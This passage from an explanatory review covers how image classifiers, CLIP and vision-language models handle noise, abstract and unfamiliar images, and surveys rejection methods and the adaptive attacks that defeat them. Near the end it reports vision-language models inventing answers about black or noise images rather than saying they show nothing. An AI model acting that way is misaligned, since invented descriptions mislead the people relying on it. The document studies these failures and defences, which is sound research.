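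The two groups disagree about whether training on noisy images helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Older results on MNIST match Sutton's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with random changes of the same maximum size as the attack, and the attack still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images, compared with 89.4% without such training. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%. Some of the disagreement may come from how resistance was measured, because training could move the nearest error further away but leave it within reach of a fixed-size attack.

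Improving one kind of resistance doesn't always improve the other. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand small crafted changes. It resisted those changes better but did no better on noisy digits. Ford and colleagues explain that the network's decision boundary is not close to flat, so their formula doesn't apply.

### Unknown classes under attack

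If one fault were behind both problems, a method that handles unfamiliar images might also help against attacks, and vice versa. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, report that neither kind of method is enough to handle the other problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknown classes. They added OpenMax, which rejects unfamiliar images by giving them an extra "unknown" label, and used the fast gradient sign method to attack images from both the known and unknown classes.

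| Images and network | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for telling known from unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary network | 96.0% | 81.2% |
| Attacked images, ordinary network | 31.8% | 51.5% |
| Attacked images, Shao and colleagues' network | 88.2% | 79.1% |

Under attack, the ordinary network distinguished known from unknown images barely better than chance (50%), and its ability to do so was limited even without an attack. The attack used a step size of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is large for colour photographs, and the changes would be easy to see. A rejection method might hold up better against a subtler attack.

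The evidence that defences against attacks miss unknown classes is less complete. Shao and colleagues tested two such defences, both with OpenMax added, but reported results only for attacked images, so we can't tell how well the defended networks would detect an unaltered photograph of an unknown class. On attacked images, the defences helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. In a related test with photographs from other datasets, the ordinary network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 76 to 82 without an attack and 4 to 7 with one. Training on attacked images raised the score under attack to about 35, and the team's own network reached 44 to 47.

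Another of their comparisons, apparently with a stronger, multi-step attack, measured how much training on attacked images helps with both problems. The attack cut accuracy on known classes from 92.7% to 8.6%, and the training brought it back to 69.9%. The attack also cut AUROC from 83.7% to 45.9%, and the training brought it back to 66.1%. The training therefore restored about 73% of the lost accuracy and 53% of the lost AUROC. The second figure would be close to zero if the two problems had nothing in common.

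OpenMax's failure under attack is weak evidence that attacks and confident labels for meaningless images have separate causes. OpenMax judges how unfamiliar an image is from the network's own features, and an attack can change those features as easily as it changes the label. OpenMax could therefore fail under attack even if both problems had the same cause.

### Which parts of the fault are shared

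Attacks and confident labels on meaningless images both depend partly on how networks respond to changes in a very large number of pixels. Many small contributions add up, and nothing makes the total level off when an image is unlike the training data. This lets an attacker move a photograph across a nearby decision boundary, and it can also put one label far ahead of the others for a noise image. Results from Hein and colleagues' training method support this connection. The method penalised high confidence only on noise and images near it, but in some cases it also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from ordinary photographs.

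A classifier's failure to judge whether a picture is plausible matters mainly for meaningless images. An attacked photograph of a panda is still a plausible picture, and the right label is among the classifier's options. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether modelling the distribution of images, $p(x)$, would stop attacks. Their generative network mislabelled only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of attacked ones. Modelling $p(x)$ didn't protect this network from attacks, but one failure doesn't rule out that a better generative model would resist them.

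Reliance on fragments also seems largely separate from sensitivity to attacks. Carter and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist crafted perturbations also gave confident answers based on small sets of pixels that mean nothing to people. Combining several networks partly reduced this reliance, but it did little against attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, where an attack on twelve MNIST networks together still produced a 91.1% error rate. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

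Repairs aimed at one kind of unfamiliar image may not help with another. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training Inception v3 on noise raised its accuracy on photographs with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on photographs with artificial fog. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images got 55% right when the contrast was very low, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Fog and low contrast remove detail, so a network that has learned to ignore the fine detail added by noise may miss what little evidence a foggy photograph still contains.

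## Letting a classifier decline to answer

A classifier that can decline to answer still needs a rule for when to do so, or examples from which to learn one. In *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, Roos (2020) gave MNIST networks an eleventh output, meaning that the picture shows no digit. The networks he trained only on digits never gave this output, even for images of random noise.

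Any rule for declining to answer will sometimes reject ordinary photographs too. A classifier that rejected every picture would never mislabel static, but it would be useless. Evaluating a method therefore requires both the share of unfamiliar pictures it rejects and the share of ordinary pictures it wrongly rejects. Some papers give only a combined score, which shows neither rate.

### A minimum confidence

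The simplest rule sets a threshold $\varepsilon$. The classifier gives its top label only if

$$\max_j p_j(x) \ge \varepsilon ,$$

and declines otherwise. How well this works on undesigned images depends on the network. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected 4 of the 11 Pollock paintings that Hechtlinger and colleagues gave to Inception-v4, and probably most of their noise images. On the MNIST maxout network of 2014, the same threshold would have rejected fewer than 2% of the noise images.

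Fooling images are harder to reject with a confidence threshold. AlexNet's median confidence was about the same for the CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against it as for the photographs it labelled correctly. A threshold strict enough to reject half the patterns would therefore also reject about half of those photographs.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so some researchers apply the threshold to the largest logit, $\max_j o_j$, instead. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this score on a small convolutional network trained on 20 classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The other 180 served as unknowns. The AUROC was 0.83, so a photograph from a known class got a higher score than one from an unknown class 83% of the time.

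ODIN, a detector from 2017, divides all the logits by a large constant, such as 1,000, before applying softmax. With $K$ labels and numbers this small, the top probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{o_{\max} - \bar o}{1000}\right),$$

where $\bar o$ is the average logit. The score then keeps growing with the lead of the top logit instead of levelling off near 1. ODIN also changes each picture very slightly before scoring it. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. It rejected more than 78% of the pictures from each of five unfamiliar sources, one of which was Gaussian noise. On these small pictures, then, wrongly rejecting one ordinary image in 20 was enough to get rid of most undesigned inputs.

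### Distance from a typical member of the class

OpenMax, the method that Bendale and Boult introduced, uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the score for "hammerhead", but also the scores for other sharks and for whales, and it leaves the score for "baseball" low. OpenMax checks whether a new picture has the pattern that is usual for its label:

1. For each label, average the logits of the training photographs that the network labelled correctly. With 1,000 labels, each average is a list of 1,000 numbers.
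2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from the average for its class. Fit a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the ImageNet test).
3. For a new picture, take the $\alpha$ labels with the highest logits. For the label ranked $i$, measure the distance $d_i$ to the class average, and use the fitted distribution to compute $F_i(d_i)$, the estimated probability that the picture is too far away to belong.
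4. Reduce these logits, and give what they lose to an extra label, "unknown":

$$\hat v_i = v_i\left(1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)\right), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha} (v_i - \hat v_i).$$

5. Apply softmax to the revised logits, including $\hat v_0$. Decline if "unknown" comes first, or if the top probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has a decaying exponential where $F_i$ belongs. That would penalise typical pictures instead of untypical ones, but the text describes the version given here.)

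Softmax labels a picture with logits of 6 for cat, 3 for chicken and 0 for dog as "cat", with a probability of 0.95. If those logits are far from those of an average cat picture, OpenMax might cut the cat logit to 0.6 and leave the other two alone. It gives the 5.4 it removed to an "unknown" class. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.91 and "cat" about 0.01.

Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to catch fooling images, because a search that raises the score for one label does not adjust the scores of all the related labels. It caught the fooling images in their examples. The probability of "baseball" for one such image fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while the probability for a real photograph of a baseball stayed at 0.94. OpenMax also rejected a photograph of a hammerhead shark that had been altered so that AlexNet labelled it "scuba diver". Bendale and Boult concede that it would miss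 a change from one kind of shark to a similar one, because the usual patterns for the two are so alike.

For a larger test they used AlexNet and 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories not on the list, and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Rejecting an image from either of the last two groups counted as a right answer. OpenMax was right on 9,847 more images than AlexNet alone, and on 3,450 more than AlexNet with the best confidence threshold. They tuned the thresholds without using any fooling images.

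They describe the effect on ordinary photographs as modest, but give no separate rate for it. The published totals do limit what it can have been. AlexNet alone gets all 30,000 unfamiliar images wrong, so if OpenMax rejected $R$ of these and lost $L$ photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, then

$$R - L \approx 9{,}847 .$$

This ignores the few cases in which OpenMax changes one label into another. If OpenMax wrongly rejected only 5% of the roughly 28,550 photographs that AlexNet gets right, it rejected about 11,300 of the unfamiliar images, or 38%. If it rejected two thirds of the unfamiliar images, it also rejected about 10,150 of those photographs, more than a third of the total. OpenMax worked better than a threshold, but on these figures it was far from solving the problem, even for images that nobody had designed to get past it.

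Bendale and Boult didn't test noise or abstract art. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tried OpenMax with GoogLeNet on two images of uniform random noise and two CPPN patterns. With softmax, the network had labelled the four images "velvet", "window screen", "coral reef" and "coil". OpenMax rejected all four, but that is too few images to estimate a rejection rate.

### A label for none of the above

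A none-of-the-above class is an extra label trained on examples that belong to no ordinary class, which Roos calls null samples. The network has $K + 1$ outputs instead of $K$, and its training minimises

$$-\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,\,y)} \log p_y(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{z} \log p_{K+1}(z),$$

where the first average runs over labelled pictures and the second over null samples. (The two get equal weight here because Roos made half of his training images null samples.)

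Roos first tried the method on three-pixel pictures in which brightness either rises or falls across two neighbouring pixels. Every possible three-pixel picture is a point in a cube, so one can see which label the network gives each part of the cube. A network trained without null samples divided the whole cube between "rising" and "falling". After he added random noise as null samples, each label covered only a small region around its real examples, and the network assigned the rest of the cube to the extra class.

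Random noise can fill a three-dimensional cube, but it cannot cover the more than $10^{1888}$ possible images with MNIST's 784 pixels. Roos therefore added two other kinds of null sample. One was the average of two different digits, which lies between the classes. The other was a digit cut into tiles and shuffled, which keeps the strokes but destroys the shape.

All these networks labelled about 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, slightly less than networks without null samples, so they wrongly rejected at most about 1%. He then altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, using a network trained without null samples. Networks trained on all three kinds almost never gave these images a wrong digit, and they chose the extra class even when the changes were so large that the images no longer looked like digits. Networks whose only null samples were random noise did little better than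 those trained without any, so learning to reject noise did not teach them to reject much else.

The best networks also rejected too many images. They rejected nearly every image whose pixels had changed by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, although people can easily read many of those digits. Roos did not test the method on photographs, and he notes that success on MNIST doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

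Bendale and Boult object to this approach because nobody can train on examples of every unknown thing. The experiments with retraining on fooling images support their objection, since new searches usually found images that the extra class didn't catch. The extra class is most useful when the unfamiliar inputs are predictable, such as static from a particular faulty camera.

### Sets of labels that can be empty

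Hechtlinger and colleagues let the classifier return a set of labels instead of just one. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that tunes such sets to contain the right label a chosen share of the time. For each label $y$, it estimates $\hat p(x \mid y)$, how common pictures like $x$ are among pictures of that class, and includes every label that passes a threshold:

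$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat p(x \mid y) \ge \hat t_y \,\}.$$

The threshold $\hat t_y$ is set so that a share $1 - \alpha$ of the photographs of class $y$ that were not used in the estimate pass it. If no label passes its threshold, the set of predicted labels is empty and the classifier declines to answer.

In the earlier example with cats and dogs, Bayes' rule labelled a photograph and a frame of static "cat" with the same confidence. With a threshold of $10^{-22}$ for both labels, the photograph gets the set {cat}, since its probability is $10^{-20}$ among cats and $10^{-23}$ among dogs. The static gets the empty set, since neither of its probabilities is above $10^{-50}$. The method checks each label's probability separately instead of dividing by their sum, so the static's tiny probabilities rule out both labels.

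For ImageNet, the team described each picture by 2,048 features from Xception, a convolutional network, and fitted a separate probability density to each of the 1,000 classes. Densities are hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but the team argues that the estimates only have to rank pictures roughly correctly, from most to least typical.

All 100 noise images got the empty set at $\alpha = 0.01$. At this setting, the set should contain the right label for 99% of ordinary photographs, so at most about 1% of them can get an empty set. However, with such lenient thresholds, an ordinary photograph may get a long list of labels.

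All 11 Pollock paintings also got the empty set, but at $\alpha = 0.5$. At that setting, 25.2% of ordinary photographs got an empty set too, and only half got a set containing the right label. The sets had 2.7 labels on average. The method clearly does separate the paintings from photographs, because if each painting had a 25.2% chance of an empty set, all 11 would get one about once in four million times. But Hechtlinger and his co-authors report no result for the paintings at a milder setting, which would reject fewer photographs. With only 11 paintings, the true rate of empty sets for such images could also be well below 100%. If it were 76%, all 11 would still get an empty set one time in 20.

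The method returned an empty set for the photograph of Muhammad Ali and Sonny Liston only once $\alpha$ reached 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it returned empty sets for 9 of the first 20 ImageNet validation photographs, including those of a grey whale and a bakery. When it had to choose a single label, it was right on 72.1% of photographs, compared with 79% for Xception, an ordinary classifier.

Hechtlinger and his co-authors tested four attacks on photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, but they did not test fooling images. At $\alpha = 0.25$, two untargeted attacks left the right label in the set about 75% of the time, which is the intended rate. The wrong label was in the set almost as often, 68% and 72% of the time. Two targeted attacks made larger changes, and the sets were mostly empty at $\alpha = 0.5$. All four attacks aimed to change ResNet-50's label, so the results do not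 show what would happen if someone searched for images that produce a chosen set.

### Searching for images that the system accepts

Rozsa and colleagues, including Boult, found that Bendale and Boult had been too optimistic in hoping that an image would have to look like its label to get past OpenMax. Bendale and Boult had reasoned that a search would have to produce suitable scores for all the other labels too.

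They took the two CPPN patterns and the two noise images that OpenMax had rejected, along with eight photographs, and made small changes to move each one to every other label in turn. One search simply raised the score for the chosen label and lowered the rest. The other took account of the patterns of scores that OpenMax looks for. The table gives the share of labels that they reached:

| Starting image | Simple search against softmax | Simple search against OpenMax | Adapted search against OpenMax |
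|---|---|---|---|
| First CPPN pattern | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Second CPPN pattern | 99.6% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| First noise image | 99.9% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
| Second noise image | 99.0% | 75.3% | 95.1% |
| Eight photographs | 99.3% to 100% | 64.5% to 91.0% | 97.2% to 100% |

OpenMax provided some protection against the simple search but almost none against the adapted one. The altered noise images scored 0.999 out of 1 for visual similarity to the originals.

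These are targeted success rates, and many of the images may have had low confidence scores because the search stopped as soon as the chosen label ranked first. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a stingray "goldfish" with a probability of only 28.9%. Rozsa and colleagues also left out the full OpenMax procedure's minimum confidence threshold, which would have rejected some of these images. A longer search might have raised their scores, but the experiment didn't test that.

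Sehwag and colleagues found that ODIN, which rejected most unaltered unfamiliar pictures, accepted most of them after small computed changes. They ran the same test on a second detector, a classifier trained to spread its probabilities evenly over synthetic unfamiliar pictures. Both detectors still accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of altered pictures that they wrongly accepted, for changes of at most 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255:

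| Source of the pictures | ODIN, up to 8 | ODIN, up to 16 | Second detector, up to 8 | Second detector, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (another photograph collection) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Noise (Gaussian) | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

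Noise is a striking exception for ODIN, but Sehwag and his co-authors say that this depends on the network, so it may not be a general strength.

Two classifiers trained to resist attacks were easier to fool when the attacks started from Gaussian noise than when they started from ordinary test images. The first was a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Targeted attacks on it succeeded 22.9% of the time from test images and 87.9% of the time from noise, with a mean confidence of 86% from noise. The second network came with a mathematical proof that small changes to many of its ordinary images could not alter the label. Attacks on it succeeded 15.1% of the time from test images and 29.1% from noise, with a mean confidence of only 32% from noise. Neither network's training had involved unfamiliar images, so the weaker protection there is not surprising.

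Enevoldsen and colleagues tested their TinyImageNet network by altering unknown photographs to look familiar, and known ones to look unfamiliar so that the system would wrongly reject them. Altering the unknown photographs in a single step lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.12. Using many steps lowered it to 0.01, which means that an altered unknown photograph looks more familiar to the system than an unaltered known one 99% of the time. Altering the known photographs instead lowered the AUROC to 0.34 with a single step and 0.06 with many.

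Altering every picture, known or unknown, to raise its score did not lower the AUROC much, because the scores of both groups rose together. But a system with a fixed threshold would accept nearly all of the unknown pictures, because the typical altered picture scored higher than 99% of the original pictures. The experiment covers only one dataset and one network design.

A none-of-the-above class faces the same difficulty. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) studied how seven well-known attacks on image classifiers, and one on text classifiers, fail when the classifier has such a class. They then adapted the attacks and concluded that the extra class alone does not solve the problem. This matters for interpreting Roos's experiment, because his attack images came from a network without null samples and were not tailored to the networks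 that rejected them.

Sehwag and colleagues describe a partial remedy. They gave the network an extra class for unfamiliar pictures and trained it on both unaltered and attacked examples, recomputing the attacks as the network learned. Training on as little as 0.5% of an unfamiliar collection made the network considerably more resistant to attacked pictures from that collection. Some of the resistance carried over to collections not used in training. They call this a first step and ask for stronger defences.

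Rejecting a picture that wasn't designed to fool the classifier is therefore much easier than resisting a search that can adapt to the detector. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, which fit this pattern, OpenMax worked moderately well on unaltered pictures and hardly at all on attacked ones.

### Unknown things that resemble known ones

Recent work has identified a difficulty that needs no attacker. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study photographs of things that are not on the list but closely resemble something that is, such as an unlisted type of aircraft that looks like a C-47. They measure how many of the most confident mistakes get past a rejection method:

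$$\frac{\text{number of unknowns with confidence of at least 0.9 that the system accepts}}{\text{number of unknowns with confidence of at least 0.9}} .$$

A method can do well on unknowns in general but badly by this measure. With a confidence threshold, their bird classifier accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds, but 44.2% of those it classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The threshold must have been above 0.9, because a lower one would have accepted all of these confident unknowns. All the unknown birds it accepted were therefore among the confident ones, which means that about 37% of unknown birds (16.3% divided by 44.2%) were classified with a confidence of at least 0.9.

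The researchers compare many methods with their own, EGUR-A, which asks whether the predicted class has enough evidence to accept the picture. It checks how close the picture is to training examples of that class, whether another class is just as close, and whether its nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class. The worst of these checks determines a first risk score. A second score measures how much of the picture's features lies outside the range of combinations that is usual in training. EGUR-A accepts the picture if

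$$w\, r_{\text{class}} + (1 - w)\, r_{\text{overall}} \le \tau ,$$

where the two $r$ terms are the risk scores, and both the weight $w$ and the threshold $\tau$ come from known photographs alone. An older method, ViM, relies on a measure similar to the second score.

| Photographs | Method | Known photographs rejected | Confident unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Confidence threshold | 23.8% | 44.2% |
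| Birds | ViM | 39.1% | 25.8% |
| Birds | EGUR-A | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | Confidence threshold | 47.5% | 86.9% |
| Aircraft | ViM | 83.7% | 2.9% |
| Aircraft | EGUR-A | 69.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, with similar unknowns | Confidence threshold | 26.3% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet, with similar unknowns | ViM | 13.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet, with similar unknowns | EGUR-A | 23.8% | 33.6% |

On ImageNet, EGUR-A is clearly better than a confidence threshold, since it rejects slightly fewer known photographs and accepts less than half as many of the confident unknowns. On aircraft, much of its advantage comes from rejecting nearly everything. It turns away 69.8% of the aircraft it should recognise. (Chen and colleagues also compare the methods at equal rejection rates, where EGUR-A still does best on all three datasets.)

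Their most surprising claim is that a better encoder, the part of a network that computes the features, can increase the risk. On the aircraft photographs, they replaced ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a stronger and more recent encoder, and kept the confidence threshold as the rejection rule. The system then accepted and correctly labelled 49.5% of known aircraft, up from 10.1%, but it also accepted 86.9% of confident unknowns, up from 48.4%.

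This may partly be because the system with ResNet-50 accepted so few images overall. A system that correctly accepts only a tenth of the known aircraft will probably accept fewer unknown ones too. The two encoders also give high confidence to different photographs, so the two shares refer to different sets of unknowns. The result shows that a stronger encoder does not remove the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the stronger encoder made it worse.

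Enevoldsen and colleagues cite an apparently opposite finding by Vaze and colleagues, that networks with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at recognising unknown ones. Both findings can be true, because Vaze and colleagues measure performance over all unknowns, whereas Chen and colleagues look only at those the classifier is most confident about. A more accurate network could reject more unknowns overall and still accept most of those it remains confident about.

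Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, blame confident mistakes on overlap between the features of known and unknown classes, although they tested their method on data other than images. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, studied classifiers that keep adjusting themselves while in use, and found that current methods have difficulty recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones at the same time.

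People can recognise the birds and aircraft in these tests, so the error rates don't carry over directly to abstract images. Static probably lies much further from every known class, which should make it easier to reject. A tangle of thin painted lines that looks like a spider web could be harder to reject.

### What the proofs cover

Two of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantees concern different errors. The one for Hechtlinger and colleagues' sets is

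$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha ,$$

where $X$ is a new picture from the same source as the training pictures, and $Y$ is its right label. It holds for any such source and any number of training pictures, provided that separate pictures set the thresholds. An empty set never contains the right label, so the guarantee also limits how often the method wrongly rejects ordinary pictures. It makes no promise about paintings or static, which come from other sources and may have no right label. That all the Pollock paintings and noise images got empty sets is an experimental result.

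Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits the risk of giving an ordinary label to an input far from the training data, with distance measured between lists of logits. This should help with the extremely scaled-up pictures in Hein and colleagues' theorem, on which a ReLU network's confidence usually approaches 1. A confidence threshold accepts these pictures, but their logits move further from the average for every class as the pictures are scaled up, which OpenMax should detect.

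Pixel values are bounded, however, and two pictures can be far apart in pixels while their logits are close together. Rozsa and colleagues' altered noise images looked almost exactly like the original noise, so they were still far from any photograph in pixels, but their logits had moved close enough to the usual patterns for OpenMax to accept them. The proof does not rule this out, because it does not concern distance in pixels. Hein and colleagues' guarantee for RBF networks does, but those networks are much worse at recognising ordinary pictures.

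## Models that match images to text or answer in words

The classifiers described so far choose from a list of labels set during training. CLIP and similar models choose from captions supplied by the user, but they still have to choose one. Models that write their answers have no list and could describe static as static. Some nearly always do, while others describe people and objects that aren't there.

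### Choosing among captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. One network turns a picture into a row of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions. To classify a picture $x$, the user supplies captions such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption $c$:

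$$s(x,c) = \frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|} ,$$

where $g(x)$ and $f(c)$ are the two embeddings. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match, but even well-matched pairs reach only about 0.3. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies softmax, so the probabilities of the supplied captions add up to 1. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, conclude that such models are still closed-set. The closed list is now the set of captions.

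Suppose that the constant is 100, about its value in OpenAI's released models, and that a drip painting has a similarity of 0.18 to "a cat", 0.16 to "a chicken" and 0.15 to "a dog". Softmax gives "a cat" a probability of 0.84. If the user adds the caption "an abstract pattern" and its similarity to the painting is 0.25, it gets a probability of 0.999. But a photograph of a teapot might have the same similarities to the three animals and only 0.14 to "an abstract pattern", in which case the extra caption lowers the probability of "a cat" only from 0.84 to 0.83. The extra caption gives the model a correct answer for the painting, but no way to reject all the captions for the teapot.

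Published similarities for a real noise image follow the same pattern. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared the image with the titles of ten famous paintings and got values from 0.12 to 0.18, with the *Mona Lisa* highest. With the same constant, softmax over the ten titles would give *Mona Lisa* a probability of about 0.78 (the published values are rounded, so it could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.90). The image's similarity to the caption "Random noise image" was 0.28, so if that caption were added to the list, its probability would be more than 0.999.

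The extra caption has to describe something, because CLIP only measures how well a text matches a picture, and "none of the above" doesn't describe any particular picture. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested two versions of CLIP on 400 patches of a single flat colour, with captions for human, animal, cartoon and alien faces and a fifth that read "none of the above". The larger version matched 86.8% of the patches to "a human face", and the smaller one matched 31.0%. Both rates fell to zero with a different set of captions, in which the fifth described things like "a texture or pattern that is not a face". The researchers changed all the captions at once, so the new fifth caption may not account for the whole drop.

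Miller and colleagues tested whether models become less confident when the correct answer is unavailable. They classified 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with all 1,000 class names as captions, then again with each photograph's correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. CLIP's confidence separated the right answers in the first round from the wrong ones in the second with an AUROC of about 80%. Judging by the published precision, a threshold keeping 95% of the right answers would have accepted about 69% of the wrong ones. The raw similarity did worse, with an AUROC of 72%, even though it keeps the overall level that softmax discards.

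They also added 2,500 random strings, such as "braxl", as captions to match pictures that fit none of the others. With ImageBind, a newer model of the same type, this cut the wrong answers in the second round from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy in the first round fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Adding thousands of real class names doesn't solve the problem either, because both accuracy and the ability to spot unlisted objects got worse as the list grew.

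### One picture that matches many captions

Freiberger and his co-authors searched for single images that score highly for many captions at once, which they call CLIPMasterPrints. The search looks for the image whose worst match is as good as possible:

$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k) .$$

Using the average instead could produce an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest badly. They tried three methods. The first starts from a random image and follows the gradient. The second starts from an existing picture and changes no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255. The third, which needs no access to CLIP's weights, varies the input of a separate image generator and keeps the variations that score well. It took 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each.

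The table shows results for two tasks, each with its own images. One used the ten painting titles and the other used 25 ImageNet labels. For the ImageNet task, each percentage is the share of real photographs that scored lower for their own label than the fooling image did.

| Image | Similarity to the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted labels | Photographs outscored, 975 other labels |
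|---|---|---|---|
| The real painting, for its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | – | – |
| Gradient search from a random image | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Altered picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Search without the weights | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |

These images are less of a threat to classification than one would expect from their similarity scores. The first fooling image matches all ten titles almost equally well, so softmax would probably give no title more than about 0.2, and a classifier that requires a minimum confidence would reject it. The main danger is in image search, where a system ranks pictures by their similarity to one caption, so a single such image in the database could come first for many unrelated searches. The unoptimised noise image never scored as high for a title as the painting with that title.

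CLIP's image embeddings and caption embeddings cluster in different places, a separation known as the modality gap. As a defence, the team shifted the two clusters towards each other, which cut the first method's result from 99.92% to 3.2%. New searches against the shifted model still reached 63.2% with access to its weights and 38.64% without. The team also trained a detector that distinguished altered pictures from unaltered ones with 99% accuracy, but they did not test it against a search that tries to evade it.

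Later work has extended these 2023 results. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes "hubs", single items, including audio clips, that a search system returns for many irrelevant queries. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applies SPOOF's pixel-by-pixel search to a white canvas, aiming for one caption at a time. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the chosen caption ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of targets, after changes to about 0.3% of the colour values. The average similarity between image and caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs and 0.18 for the blank canvas. Randomly coloured dots did not have this effect. The search also worked on DINOv3, a network trained on images without any text, so captions can't be the cause.

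### Describing noise in words

A vision-language model feeds a picture's embeddings into a language model, which writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. The language model still applies softmax at every step, but over a vocabulary from which it can build any sentence, including "this is only noise". It can therefore describe static correctly, so its error rate on static is meaningful.

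Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions, replacing the original photographs with black images and then with Gaussian noise. The noise stayed within the normal range of pixel values. The table shows how often each model invented an answer instead of refusing or pointing out the problem:

| Model | Black image | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |
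| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% |

Another language model scored the answers, and a manual check found it about 95% accurate. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 invented answers for 76.4% of black images, more than the 11-billion version did. The two Qwen3-VL models did far better than their predecessors, which Hong and Quan tentatively attribute to changes in the later stages of training.

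The models that invented answers had not simply missed that the image was black. Hong and Quan trained a simple classifier on each model's internal numbers, and it told black images from the original photographs at least 99% of the time for all nine. That doesn't show that the models use this information when they write. (Earlier versions of the paper claimed that models almost never refuse. Hong and Quan withdrew the claim after finding that they had counted many refusals as invented answers.)

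Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace invented answers to the training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the right answer. The lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the picture exceeds the lowest possible loss for one that uses it by

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is small if people could mostly guess the answer from the question. Ordinary training also never shows the model a blank picture, so nothing teaches it what to write about one.

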